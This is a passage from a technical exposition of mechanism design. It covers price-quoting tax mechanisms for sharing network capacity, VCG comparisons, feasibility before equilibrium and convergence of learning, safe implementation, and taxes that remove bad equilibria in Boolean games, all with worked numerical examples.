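| Complementary slackness | λ(C − Σxᵢ) = 0 | Capacity is free if some of it is idle |
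| Stationarity | vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every user i | Every user values a little more capacity at exactly the price |

If values are strictly concave and the best allocation gives every user something, only that allocation meets all four conditions. Strong implementation then follows if an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium meets the conditions with the users' quoted price as λ.

### Why only the best allocation is stable

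The designer meets the two feasibility conditions herself by never allocating more than the capacity and never accepting negative prices. The users' incentives must ensure that the remaining conditions hold.

The users must first agree on a price. If they do not, at least one user i quotes more than the average of the others. By quoting exactly that average instead, user i would save

(pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)² + η p̄₋ᵢ(pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)(C − Σxⱼ)²,

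which is positive. For example, if user 1 quotes 5 and user 2 quotes 3, user 1 saves at least 4 by switching to 3. User 1's payment for capacity stays the same, because it depends only on user 2's price. The argument starts from a user above the average because one below it may not want to move: quoting a higher price increases the idle-capacity charge if some of the link is unused.

Suppose all users quote the same positive price p while S units of capacity are idle. A user who lowers their price by ε pays a mismatch charge of ε² but saves ηpεS² on the idle-capacity charge. So any cut smaller than ηpS² is profitable, provided the price stays nonnegative. With p = 4, S = 1 and η = 0.1, a cut of 0.2 costs 0.04 and saves 0.08. In equilibrium, then, the users can quote a positive price only if the link is full, a condition called complementary slackness.

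Stationarity holds because a user whose marginal value differs from the common price p gains by changing their demand. If their marginal value is above p, they gain by asking for more, even when the link is full, because the scaling rule gives a larger share to anyone who raises their demand. If it is below p, they gain by asking for less. This leaves some capacity idle, but the resulting charge grows with the square of the idle amount, so a small enough cut is always worthwhile. In the earlier example, if user 1 has 5 of the 6 units at a price of 4, cutting back by 0.1 units loses 0.21 in value and saves 0.4 in payments, while the idle-capacity charge is only 0.016 if η = 0.1. With only a fine for excess use, the same cut would save user 1 nothing.

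Prices that are too high and prices that are too low are unstable for different reasons. If both users quote 8, user 1 wants 2 units and user 2 wants none, so 4 units are idle and the users lower their prices. If both quote 2, they want 5 and 3 units, more than the link can carry. Neither gains by quoting a higher price, since that would only add a mismatch charge, so each keeps raising their demand to get a larger share, and the demands never settle.

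The second case resembles the integer game and also depends on unlimited messages. If the designer refused demands above 100, both users could ask for 100 and receive 3 units each at a price of 2. User 2 would want exactly 3 units at that price, and user 1 would want more but could not ask for it. This would be an equilibrium with a total value of 42 instead of 44, and a higher cap would not remove it. Healy and Mathevet note that the literature commonly leaves messages unbounded, which eliminates equilibria at the edge of the message space. The tax therefore replaces the integer game's contest over outcomes with marginal incentives, but it still partly relies on a contest that nobody can win.

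### The equilibrium of the two-user link

It remains to show that an equilibrium exists. Let x* be the best allocation and λ* its shadow price, and suppose that every user i quotes λ* and demands xᵢ*. A user who deviates still pays λ* per unit, because the others set that price, and may also owe a mismatch or idle-capacity charge. The deviator's utility is therefore at most

vᵢ(xᵢ) − λ*xᵢ

for whatever amount xᵢ they end up with. This expression is strictly concave and has a slope of zero at xᵢ*, so it is highest there, and no deviation is profitable.

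In the example, the shadow price is 4. User 1 maximises 12x − x² − 4x by taking 4 units, and user 2 maximises 8x − x² − 4x by taking 2. They pay 16 and 8, leaving them with utilities of 16 and 4. Both do better than if they stayed out and got 0. Taking part is individually rational whenever values are concave, because every unit up to xᵢ* is then worth at least its price to the user.

The users can send different messages in different equilibria. Demands of 8 and 4 also lead to 4 and 2 units after scaling, at the same price and with the same taxes. Strong implementation allows this because it requires only that every equilibrium yield the desired outcome.

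The method also works when some users share capacity. In an earlier paper, Sinha and Anastasopoulos consider networks that send the same film to a group of viewers. Each link carries the film only once, at the highest rate that anyone in the group receives. Suppose user 1 is two such viewers, who value x units at 7x − x²/2 and 5x − x²/2. Their values add up to 12x − x², so the film should still get 4 units at a price of 4. The viewers divide this price according to their marginal values, so the first pays 3 per unit and the second pays 1. As with the residents' park, they pay different prices for a shared good, and their payments together cover the value user 2 loses by going without the capacity.

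### Returning the money

The users pay 24 in total for capacity that may cost the designer nothing to provide. She can return the money without changing anyone's incentives if each user's rebate depends only on the other users' messages. With two users, she can simply give each of them an amount equal to the other's demand multiplied by the other's quoted price:

| | User 1 | User 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
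| Units | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Value | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Tax | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Rebate | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Tax minus rebate | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Utility | 24 | 20 | 44 |

In effect, user 1 pays 8 to user 2. Neither user can affect their own rebate, so the rebates don't change which deviations are profitable. The rebates cannot be negative, so everyone still wants to take part.

With three or more users, Sinha and Anastasopoulos's formula splits each user's equilibrium payment equally among all the others, which gives people a reason to join just for the rebate. A third person with almost no use for the link would receive about 12, half of the total the first two pay. The designer therefore has to decide who may take part before promising to return the money.

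Two users are enough to balance the budget in equilibrium, but only if their demands fit within the link's capacity. If they demand 8 and 4 units, the designer still collects 24 because she taxes what they receive. But the rebates depend on what they ask for, so they double to 16 and 32, and she loses 24. Sinha and Anastasopoulos solve this in their mechanism for shared films by asking users to also report the factor by which the designer scales the demands. Users pay a charge that grows with the square of their error, and the designer multiplies each user's rebate by the factor that the others report. In this example everyone reports ½, which brings the rebates back to 8 and 16.

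Sinha and Anastasopoulos need at least five users on every link to balance the budget outside equilibrium as well. The designer must then also return the mismatch and idle-capacity charges. Multiplying out the idle-capacity charge produces terms with two users' prices and two users' demands. Returning such a term to any of those four users would let that user influence their own rebate, so it has to go to a fifth. These rebates balance the budget only when the demands fit within the link's capacity, and η has to be small enough that nobody would rather stay out.

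### What the proof assumes

The designer needs to know only that the users' valuations belong to a broad class, but the mechanism can fail outside that class. Strict concavity makes the four conditions sufficient for the best allocation and ensures that a suitable price exists. Suppose instead that each user can use only exactly 4 units, for a video call worth 10 to user 1 and 8 to user 2. The link can carry only one call, so user 1 should make it. At a price between 2 and 2.5 per unit, only user 1 would buy, but 2 units would be left idle because nobody would pay for them. The users would therefore undercut any positive price. At a price of zero, both would want to make a call and would keep raising their demands. The mechanism therefore has no equilibrium and fails even the weak test.

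The second assumption is that the best allocation gives every user something. If user 1's value rose to 24x − x², even the sixth unit would be worth more to user 1 than the first unit is to user 2. User 1 should then have the whole link, and stationarity for user 2 becomes an inequality, requiring only that the first unit be worth no more to user 2 than the price. The mechanism requires every demand to exceed a very small minimum, so the users can come close to this allocation but cannot reach it.

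Every link must also have at least two users, because a user alone on a link has nobody to quote a price for them, which leaves the tax formula undefined. The same problem arises in the network with shared films, where some of the limits in the KKT conditions concern only one viewer. Sinha and Anastasopoulos handle it by asking each viewer in a group to quote a second price, which applies to a neighbour.

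The proof covers only equilibria in which users don't randomise. When others send random messages, a user cares about the average effect of a deviation, so the step-by-step argument no longer applies. Each user still has a single best price for any given demand, because the mismatch charge is squared. But users might randomise over their demands, and the proof does not rule out an inefficient equilibrium in which they do.

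### Why the result agrees with Maskin's condition

Since the mechanism gives only one allocation and one set of taxes for any given values, its outcomes must be monotonic. To see why, suppose user 1 has 4 units and a marginal value of 4, which then rises to 5. User 1 would now buy a little more capacity at 4.5 per unit, which they would have refused before, so the original outcome has fallen in their ranking. If the marginal value dropped to 3 instead, user 1 would sell a little at 3.5, which they would also have refused before. Therefore, if an outcome falls in nobody's ranking, every marginal value is unchanged. The old price then still satisfies all four conditions, so the mechanism gives the same allocation and taxes.

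These small trades are the test allocations of Maskin's theory. In Repullo's mechanism, a whistle-blower names one, and the designer checks it against a description of everyone's preferences. Here, a user objects by changing their demand, and the price quoted by the others prevents that user from profiting from a false objection. The messages can therefore be much smaller.

The mechanism reproduces the outcome of a competitive market, in which everyone buys as much as they want at a common price. Competitive outcomes are monotonic as long as people have room to trade a little in either direction. *Implementation of the Walrasian correspondence* (Bochet, 2007) gives an example of how monotonicity can fail at the boundary, where they lack that room. With names added here for the two people and goods, Ann and Bob each start with 2 loaves of bread and 2 bottles of wine. Bread costs twice as much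 as wine. In the competitive outcome, Ann has 1 loaf and all 4 bottles, and Bob has 3 loaves. Ann values each of the first 4 bottles as much as a loaf, but any further bottle only as much as a third of a loaf, so she does not want to buy more.

Now suppose that Ann starts to value every bottle as much as a loaf. At the same prices, she would want a fifth and a sixth bottle, so the outcome is no longer competitive. But there are only 4 bottles, and her ranking of everything she could have hasn't changed, so no mechanism limited to possible outcomes can detect the difference. Bochet proves that switching to any of the other commonly used equilibrium concepts doesn't help.

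### Comparison with VCG and smaller messages

The best-known way to achieve efficiency with taxes is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each user reports a full valuation, and the designer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each user then pays the loss their presence causes the others, calculated from the others' reports. The second-price auction is the special case with a single object. On the link, honest reports lead to the best split, and each user pays 4 because user 1's presence reduces user 2's value from 16 to 12, and user 2's presence reduces user 1's from 36 to 32.

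Honesty is a dominant strategy under VCG, which is an advantage over the three-part tax, but VCG has bad equilibria for the same reason as the second-price auction. Suppose user 1 claims to value the first 2 units at 100 each and any further units at nothing, while user 2 makes the same claim about the first 4 units. The designer gives them 2 and 4 units, and neither pays anything because their claims do not conflict. User 2 gets their favourite amount for free, and user 1 would have to pay 100 per unit to get more, so this is an equilibrium, but its total value is only 36. Chung and Ely find that a generalised VCG mechanism for bidders whose valuations depend on each other's information also has many inefficient equilibria.

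VCG also requires users to describe their whole valuations. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, avoid this by letting each user send a single number that stands for a complete valuation. For example, the number w might stand for the valuation w ln x. The designer applies the VCG rules to these stand-in valuations, and users choose their numbers accordingly. In the two-user example, they send 16 and 8 and receive 4 and 2 units. At those amounts, the stand-ins have marginal values of 16/4 and 8/2, both equal to the true shadow price of 4. The users pay about 8.8 and 6.5, and a different family of stand-ins would change the designer's revenue.

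For a single link, this does as well as the three-part tax and needs half as many numbers. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms* (2017) credits three independent papers with discovering that such small messages can give full efficiency in equilibrium. In *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, Yang and Hajek (2006) show that a class of these mechanisms has a unique equilibrium under mild conditions. The three-part tax has an advantage in networks with many constraints, where, according to Sinha and Anastasopoulos, VCG with one-number messages may also have inefficient equilibria. The three-part tax rules these out, but it requires users to quote extra prices for each link.

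Some network goals do not need real payments. Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, considers users who each want the highest possible rate along a fixed path, where the rate depends on the narrowest link. The designer gives all users the same budget of artificial money, which is worthless outside the mechanism. They divide it among the links and receive a share of each in proportion to their bids. Instead of limiting the sum of a user's bids, the designer limits the sum of the bids raised to the power 1 − ρ. For any ρ below 1, every equilibrium without randomisation then maximises

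(Σuᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where uᵢ is user i's rate. When ρ is 0, this stands for the product of the rates, and lower values of ρ give more weight to the users with the lowest rates. The plain sum, at ρ = 1, is the one case in this family that Plaut leaves open.

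## What if the constraint must hold before equilibrium is reached?

Users of a real network do not know each other's valuations, so they cannot work out the equilibrium in advance. The usual defence of Nash equilibrium here is that users play repeatedly, respond to what they see and eventually reach equilibrium. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2014), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, accept this defence but call it "weak in our opinion". Relying on repeated play also makes hard constraints difficult to enforce, because a tax deters a violation only once users have responded to it, and in the meantime the link still cannot carry more than its capacity.

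In the example of the two-user link, capacity is 6 and each user is fined 4 per unit of excess. In the only equilibrium, the users take 4 and 2 units. But if each expects to have the link to themselves on the first day, user 1 asks for 6 units and user 2 asks for 4. Together they exceed capacity by 4 units, so each owes a fine of 16. If each then responds to what the other did the day before, they ask for 4 and 2 units on the second day and stay there. The fine brings demand within capacity by the second day, but it doesn't prevent the violation on the first.

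Practice rounds before the link opens do not fully avoid the problem. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) point out that users have a reason to learn correctly only if the allocations and taxes are real. They therefore want off-equilibrium feasibility, meaning that every profile of messages, not only an equilibrium, leads to an outcome within the constraints.

### Granting requests and taxing the excess

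Kakhbod and Teneketzis (2009), in *An Efficient Game Form for Unicast Service Provisioning*, grant every request. Each user asks for an amount no larger than the smallest capacity on their route, and quotes a price for each link. If two users share a link of capacity C, user 1 pays

t₁ = p₂x₁ + (p₁ − p₂)²/α + (2/γ)p₂(p₁ − p₂)(C − x₁ − x₂) + overload tax,

where α and γ are large positive constants. The first three terms do much the same work as the three-part tax. The overload tax is infinite if user 1 requests anything at all while total requests exceed C, and it is zero otherwise.

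The exemption for users who request nothing matters because an infinite penalty on everybody could leave users stuck in an overload. With the exemption, any user can escape the tax by requesting nothing, so no overload can be an equilibrium.

The overload tax also undermines the proof that every equilibrium is efficient. Kakhbod and Teneketzis assume that each user's marginal value equals the price in equilibrium. This can fail on a full link, because a user who wants more capacity cannot request it without facing the infinite tax. Suppose both users quote a price of 0 and request 3 units each, which fills the link. User 1 values a little more capacity at 6 per unit, and user 2 values it at 2. Neither gains by requesting more, which would trigger the tax, or less, since capacity is free. Quoting a positive price would only add a mismatch charge. The users are in equilibrium with a total value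 of 42, when 44 is possible.

The same reasoning applies to every split of the 6 units that a harsh fine makes stable, which are those giving user 1 between 2 and 6. The mechanism strongly implements the limit but only weakly implements the best split. This applies to the 2009 version, and Kakhbod and Teneketzis published a correction to it in 2013.

The budget balances whenever the requests fit, but if a link has only two users, their money must go to someone who does not use it. In the efficient equilibrium of the example, an outsider receives all 24.

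Kakhbod and Teneketzis interpret equilibrium as the end of a process in which users "grope their way to a stationary message". They have no algorithm that reaches it, and they believe that repeated best replies do not always converge. Before equilibrium, users' requests can exceed the link's capacity. The designer has promised to grant these requests but cannot, even if the tax on them is infinite.

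### Allocating only what fits

The alternative is to accept any demands but never to allocate more than the capacity. Sinha and Anastasopoulos do this by proportional allocation. In the simplest version, from 2014, user i demands yᵢ and receives

xᵢ = Cyᵢ/Σyⱼ.

The capacity is 6 units, and two users demand 8 and 4, for a total of 12. The designer multiplies each demand by 6/12, so the users receive 4 and 2 units.

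A graph can show the rule, with user 1's units on the horizontal axis and user 2's on the vertical axis. The allocations that fit form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). The demands are the point (8, 4), which lies outside the triangle. A straight line from (0, 0) to this point crosses the triangle's sloping edge at (4, 2), which is the allocation. User 1 has twice as much as user 2 everywhere on the line, so the users keep the ratio they asked for.

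This version also stretches small demands, so 2 and 1 become 4 and 2 as well. Stretching causes a problem when only one user wants capacity, because that user gets the whole link however little they ask for. Suppose user 2 values x units at only 5x − x², and both users quote a price of 5.5. User 1 would like to buy 3.25 units, but can only get 6 units or none. All 6 are worth 36 to user 1 and cost 33, so user 1 buys them. User 2 buys nothing because even the first unit is worth less than the price. This is an equilibrium with a total value of 36, although a split of 4.75 and 1.25 would be worth about 39.1.

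Sinha and Anastasopoulos found that pure scaling creates extra equilibria of this kind, which they remove with a special rule. Under this rule, a lone user who asks for y units on a link with a capacity of 6 receives 6y/(y + 1). User 1 can then buy less than the whole link, leaving some of it idle, and the users start to undercut the price. The 2015 version instead leaves demands unchanged if they fit within the capacity.

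If there are several links, the designer follows the line from the origin only as far as the first limit it meets. Suppose user 2 also crosses a second link, with a capacity of 2, and shares it with user 3, who demands 4 units. The first link requires scaling demands by 6/12 and the second by 2/8, so the designer gives all three users a quarter of what they asked for, which is 2, 1 and 1 units. Half of the first link stays idle, and user 1 gets less because of a bottleneck on a link they don't use. Enforcing the limits out of equilibrium can therefore waste capacity, although the waste disappears if the users reach equilibrium.

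Scaling towards zero does not work for every kind of limit. If user 1 may not have more than user 2, then demands of 8 and 4 break the rule, and so does any smaller pair in the same ratio. The general version therefore draws the line from a point θ just inside the permitted region:

x = θ + k(y − θ),

where k is the largest number, up to 1, that keeps x within the limits. If capacity is the only limit and θ is (0.1, 0.1), then k is 5.8/11.8, or about 0.49, and the users receive about 3.98 and 2.02 units. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that the allocation is feasible for every message. Their proof of efficiency is narrower: once they have grouped users who must receive equal amounts, it covers only limits that no one's extra use can help to meet.

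Proportional allocation also removes the bad splits that the overload tax permits, because a user who demands more still gets a larger share of a full link. For example, if both users demand 3 units at a price of zero, user 1 can raise its demand to 5 and receive 3.75.

### Do the users reach equilibrium?

Even if every step is feasible, the process may never reach an equilibrium. For example, users may keep raising their demands when prices are too low. To prove convergence, theorists often look for a contraction, which is a rule that brings any two message profiles closer together. If best replies reduce the distance to equilibrium by at least 20% in each round, a distance of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 or less in 20 rounds.

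Healy and Mathevet showed that contraction leads users to equilibrium under many kinds of adjustment. Users may respond to the last round, to an average of the last ten rounds, or to everything they have seen so far. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* applies this result to users who can hear only their neighbours in a communication network. Each of N users sends a demand yᵢ and an estimate of everyone's demand. If the estimates are accurate, user i receives

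xᵢ = yᵢ − (average of the others' demands) + C/N.

These amounts always add up to C. The price rises with total demand, and users pay a charge for inaccurate estimates.

The designer must know a number η above 1 such that each user's marginal value falls by more than 1/η but less than η per extra unit. In the two-user example it falls by 2, so η = 3 works. The designer can then choose the mechanism's constants so that best replies form a contraction.

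Sinha and Anastasopoulos simulated 31 users, each sending 32 numbers, with η = 25. The distance to equilibrium shrank exponentially on both networks they tried, a binary tree and a random network in which any two users had a 30% chance of a direct connection. Convergence was faster on the random network, where information travels between users in fewer steps.

Because news spreads slowly, the mechanism can also allocate too much. Suppose three users share 6 units, all demands are 0, and each user has 2 units. Users 1 and 3 hear about each other only through user 2. If user 1 raises their demand to 2, user 1's allocation rises to 4 and user 2's falls to 1, but user 3's stays at 2 because user 2's estimate is out of date, so the total is 7. A round later, user 2 has passed on the news, user 3's allocation falls to 1, and the total returns to 6.

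Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, start from the properties they want and let these determine the tax. They assume that payments are quadratic in the users' prices and requests. They then write efficiency, a unique equilibrium, budget balance and individual rationality as conditions on the matrices of coefficients. Some of these are linear matrix inequalities, which limit the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends linearly on the unknown coefficients. Standard software can solve such problems. For one link and two users, their payment formula simplifies to

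t₁ = α[½(p₁ − p₂)² + p₁(C − x₁ − x₂) + p₂(2x₁ − x₂ − C/2)],

where α is the slowest rate at which anyone's marginal value falls. It is 2 in the example.

If both prices are positive, user 1's best price satisfies p₁ − p₂ = x₁ + x₂ − C, and user 2's satisfies p₂ − p₁ = x₁ + x₂ − C. Both equations can hold only if the prices are equal and the link is exactly full. Each user then buys capacity until its marginal value is α times the common price. In the example, both users quote a price of 2, capacity costs 4 per unit, and the users take 4 and 2 units. User 1 pays 12 to user 2, so the budget balances.

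A similar argument works for more users, starting from those who quote the highest and lowest prices. This argument is needed because the proof by Garjani and colleagues has a gap. Their uniqueness condition requires a strict form of concavity even when everyone raises their price by the same amount, but their efficiency condition makes the quadratic price terms cancel in that case, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The formula is still sound because every equilibrium gives the best allocation.

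In Garjani and colleagues' learning procedure, users move only part of the way towards a cautious best reply in each round, and they may have to estimate their own values from samples. The researchers prove that the expected squared distance to equilibrium goes to zero under several conditions. Prices must have an upper limit, and the best-reply rule must never move two message profiles further apart. They assume the second condition in general and justify it for quadratic valuations. The number of samples must also grow exponentially. Even growth of 4% a round would multiply it by more than six million in 400 rounds.

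They tested the procedure on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 nodes, 76 road segments and six charging stations. Fifty simulated electric-car drivers each chose where to charge and how to get there. The stations could supply between 259 and 593 kilowatt-hours, and travel times and electricity prices varied randomly by up to 20%. Within 400 rounds, the distance from the best allocation fell to one ten-millionth of its starting value. Drivers who moved 20% of the way each round converged faster than those who moved 50% or 80%. The payments kept final demand within the limits, and charges were high at the two stations with the least energy, which also had the cheapest electricity.

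Requests can still exceed capacity before equilibrium, because drivers receive whatever they request. Under the formula, a user can even receive a payment during an overload. Suppose the two users of a link request 6 and 4 units, which exceeds its capacity by 4. If user 1 quotes a price of 4 and user 2 quotes 0, user 1 receives 16. This reward encourages users to quote higher prices, which makes capacity more expensive for others and reduces later requests, but it does not remove the excess in the current round.

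The designer therefore has to choose between keeping within the limit at every step and having a proof that users converge. Proportional allocation guarantees the first, but Sinha and Anastasopoulos do not prove convergence for the mechanism that uses it. The two mechanisms with convergence proofs can break the limit before users converge. Adding proportional allocation to them would not automatically give both guarantees, because it would change the best replies that the proofs depend on.

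### When the designer does not know the supply

A network operator knows the link's capacity, but the designer in an exchange economy may not know the supply, which consists of what people own. In a 1995 paper on this problem, Hurwicz, Maskin and Andrew Postlewaite assume that people can understate their endowments (what they own at the start) but cannot overstate them, because the designer can ask to see the goods. She can then keep every outcome feasible by distributing only what people have shown her.

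Concealment restricts the goals the designer can implement. Suppose Ann owns 4 loaves, Bob and Carol own 1 each, and the designer wants everyone to have 2. If Ann can hide her bread and eat it later, she can show nothing and still have at least 4 loaves. Even if Bob and Carol know what she has done, the designer cannot redistribute hidden bread. An implementable goal must therefore leave everyone at least as well off as their own endowment would.

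The restriction is weaker if people can only destroy their goods, not hide them. Ann would then lose any bread she did not show, and the designer could leave her with nothing. The argument against equal shares no longer applies, because Ann would rather have 2 loaves than none.

### Outcomes that remain acceptable after a mistake

A designer might want to preserve more than feasibility when somebody deviates. Malachy Gavan and Antonio Penta's *Safe Implementation* covers this more general case. In each state θ, the designer names a set S(θ) of acceptable outcomes, which includes the desired ones. Safe implementation requires every equilibrium to give a desired outcome, and the outcome to remain acceptable whenever up to k players deviate from an equilibrium.

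For a link, the acceptable outcomes are those within its capacity. Proportional allocation is safe however many users deviate, because no message can produce an allocation that exceeds capacity. Granting requests is not safe even for k = 1, since a single user can overload a full link by asking for more.

The energy example shows how a designer can make a mechanism safer. In the original version, a mistake by one consumer could lead to nuclear power. Suppose the authority finds nuclear power unacceptable but would tolerate coal. It can replace nuclear power with coal:

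| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Oil | Coal |
| Bottom | Coal | Gas |

The equilibria are unchanged, because Left is still always better for Bob in state 1 and Bottom is always better for Alice in state 2. So the mechanism still strongly implements the goal, and a single mistake now leads to coal.

This works because coal can also serve as the test allocation. Alice ranks it below oil in state 1 but above oil in state 2. If oil and gas were the only acceptable fuels, no such test would exist, because neither consumer's preference between them changes with the state.

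In general, a lone deviator may reach only acceptable outcomes, so safety shrinks the list of possible test allocations. Maskin monotonicity becomes the stricter requirement that, for every a in F(θ),

if Lᵢ(a, θ) ∩ S(θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

The proof is the same as before. If no acceptable test allocation exists, the equilibrium from state θ is still an equilibrium in state θ′, with the same outcome.

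Safety also restricts how the acceptable set can vary. If the same messages are an equilibrium in two states, then every outcome that one player can reach by deviating from them must be acceptable in both. Suppose there is a third state in which the consumers have the same rankings as in state 1, but a strike has made coal unacceptable. Every mechanism then has the same equilibria in both states, so the designer must prevent a single deviator from obtaining coal in state 1 too, and she loses her only safe test. Gavan and Penta show that safe implementation is possible under an adapted version of no veto power and comonotonicity, their condition on how the goal and the acceptable set vary together.

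These requirements are mild for a link shared by users who pay taxes, because users can reveal a change in their values through small trades that fit within the capacity. The requirements are severe when the designer tolerates few outcomes other than the ones she wants. In the extreme case, she accepts only one outcome in each state, even after one player deviates. No player can then change an equilibrium's outcome by deviating alone, so the same messages are an equilibrium whatever the players' preferences. She can therefore implement only goals that choose the same outcome in every state.

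## When can taxes on actions remove every bad equilibrium of an existing game?

In the mechanisms discussed so far, the designer writes the rules without knowing what the players want. By contrast, a government may know exactly what two firms want, and a warehouse owner knows what tasks the robots have, but neither can redesign the game. They can only tax some of the players' actions and hope that every remaining equilibrium is one they want. Whether this works depends on what the players would give up to avoid a tax.

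### Players who put their goals first

Paul Harrenstein and colleagues introduced Boolean games in 2001. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a logical formula as a goal. The goal may contain variables that other players control, so a player often cannot reach it alone. An outcome sets every variable to true or false.

Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, add costs and taxes. Setting a variable to true or false may cost its owner something, and the designer can tax either setting. A taxation scheme is a list of these taxes. The players put their goals first, so they prefer any outcome that meets their goal to any outcome that does not, whatever the expense. They use expense only to choose between outcomes that both meet the goal or both miss it. If eᵢ is what player i spends on costs and taxes, and μᵢ is the most that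 i could possibly spend, then i's utility is

uᵢ = 1 + μᵢ − eᵢ if the goal is met,

uᵢ = −eᵢ if it is not.

Meeting the goal always gives a utility of at least 1, and missing it never gives more than 0. Raising the taxes also raises μᵢ, so the goal's value in the formula rises with them.

Wooldridge and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive, who would not give up that goal to avoid a tax. *Hard and Soft Equilibria in Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2014) gives the example of a warehouse robot that should save energy, but never in ways that interfere with its task. The assumption is less convincing for firms, which would abandon most goals for enough money.

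Taxes can still influence how players reach their goals. In an example adapted from Wooldridge and colleagues, a factory's goal is to get rid of its waste. It can treat the waste at a cost of 10 or dump it in the river at a cost of 1, and a fish farm downstream wants it treated. Without taxes, the factory dumps it. A tax of 10 on dumping raises that cost to 11, so the factory treats the waste. This is the only equilibrium, so the tax strongly implements treatment. But no tax could make the factory keep its waste, because keeping it would mean missing its goal.

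### Why an enormous tax can fail

Suppose two firms make machines that must plug into each other. Let p be true if firm 1 uses a new type of plug and false if it uses the old one, and define q the same way for firm 2. Each firm's goal is for p and q to match, and the designer wants both to be true. This example is from Wooldridge and colleagues, except for the firms and plugs. The table shows what happens if the designer puts a tax of 1,000 on the old plug.

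| | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| p true | Match, no tax | No match, firm 2 pays 1,000 |
| p false | No match, firm 1 pays 1,000 | Match, both pay 1,000 |

Both firms using the new plug is an equilibrium, but so is both using the old one. If firm 1 alone switched to the new plug, it would save the tax of 1,000, but its machines would no longer fit firm 2's. Its utility would fall from 1 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1 to 0. The same happens with a tax of a million. The designer's objective is therefore weakly implementable, even without a tax, but no taxation scheme strongly implements it.

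Both firms would be better off if they switched from the old plug together, but a tax can only give each firm a reason to switch alone. If a match were worth a finite sum to each firm, as with quasi-linear utility, a large enough tax on the old plug would remove the equilibrium in which both keep it. With a match worth 10 and a tax of 11, each firm would switch even if it expected the other to keep the old plug.

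### Which objectives can taxes achieve?

Wooldridge and colleagues prove that an objective is weakly implementable exactly when some outcome satisfies it and leaves no player able to reach a missed goal by changing only their own variables. A player who could do so would deviate whatever the taxes were. If no player can, the designer can tax every setting that differs from the chosen outcome. Any deviation then either costs the player more without helping them or makes them miss a goal they had met.

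Let Υ be the objective, γᵢ player i's goal and Φᵢ the variables that i controls. The test is whether some outcome satisfies

Υ ∧ ⋀ᵢ (∃Φᵢ γᵢ → γᵢ),

which means that the objective holds and that every player who could reach their goal alone has already reached it. Costs do not appear in the formula because the designer can always offset them. The taxes can also be small. If all actions cost the same, any positive tax on deviations is enough, and otherwise the designer only has to even out the costs first.

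Sometimes the designer just wants the game to have an equilibrium. If one player wants q and r to match and another wants them to differ, the game is matching pennies, and no tax can give it an equilibrium. But Wooldridge and colleagues add a third player who controls a switch, p. When the switch is off, each of the first two players can also reach their goal by setting their own variable to true. The third player leaves the switch on because turning it off costs 1. A tax of 10 on leaving it on makes the third player turn it off. The first two players can then both reach their goals, so the game has an equilibrium.

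Strong implementation also requires taxes that break every bad equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium that violates the objective. Wooldridge and colleagues give an exact test for the simplest taxes, which charge 1 for one setting of each variable and 0 for the other. Exactly one outcome, v, is then free of tax, and each player pays 1 for every variable that they set differently from v. If actions have no other costs, these taxes can strongly implement the objective exactly when the designer can find a v that meets two conditions:

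- **No bad:** in every bad equilibrium of the untaxed game, some player can move closer to v without changing whether their goal is met.
- **Some good:** in at least one good equilibrium of the untaxed game, no player can do this.

A player moves closer to v by changing their own variables so that fewer of them differ from v, which lowers their tax. The designer needs to check only the equilibria of the untaxed game, because with goal-first players and no other costs, taxes can remove equilibria but never create new ones. v need not be an equilibrium itself, since its purpose is to draw players away from the bad equilibria.

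The plug example fails the first condition for every possible v, because when both firms use the old plug, neither can change anything without losing the match. The factory example meets the condition if dumping and treatment cost the same and v is "treat, don't dump", because a factory that dumps can then switch to treatment, pay less tax and still get rid of its waste.

Taxes of different sizes can achieve outcomes that equal taxes can't. Suppose the designer wants a player to avoid actions a, b and c where possible, but to choose b and c together if the only other way to reach the goal is a. The tax on a must then exceed the taxes on b and c combined, which is impossible if all three taxes are equal.

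### Hard and soft equilibria

Harrenstein and colleagues call an equilibrium hard if it remains an equilibrium whatever the costs and taxes, and soft if some costs or taxes would remove it. They prove that an equilibrium is hard exactly when every player who has a choice meets their goal and would no longer meet it if they alone changed their choice in any way. They consider this good news, because the condition is demanding and hard equilibria satisfy everyone. But the designer may want more than satisfied players. Both firms using the old plug is a hard equilibrium, so she cannot remove it with taxes even though she wants to.

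Even if every bad equilibrium is soft, the designer may be unable to remove them all. Suppose two guards each want at least one of them to be on duty. Without taxes, there are three equilibria: both guards on duty, only the first, and only the second. All are soft, and the designer can remove any two, but not all three. To remove the equilibrium with both on duty, she must make one guard, say the first, prefer to leave. Once the first guard leaves, the second cannot leave without missing the goal, and the first still prefers to stay away. So the second guard alone on duty is an equilibrium.

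*Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2017) gives a three-player example in which removing two bad equilibria always creates one that is worse for everybody. It also gives the exact condition for removing a set of equilibria when each player's tax can depend on the whole outcome. A set of outcomes is dominating if any player who leaves it by changing only their own variables loses a goal they had met. Taxes can remove every equilibrium from a given set exactly when each of the smallest dominating sets inside it contains a cycle of changes by at least two players, none of whom gives up a goal along the way. The guards' three outcomes form a dominating set without such a cycle.

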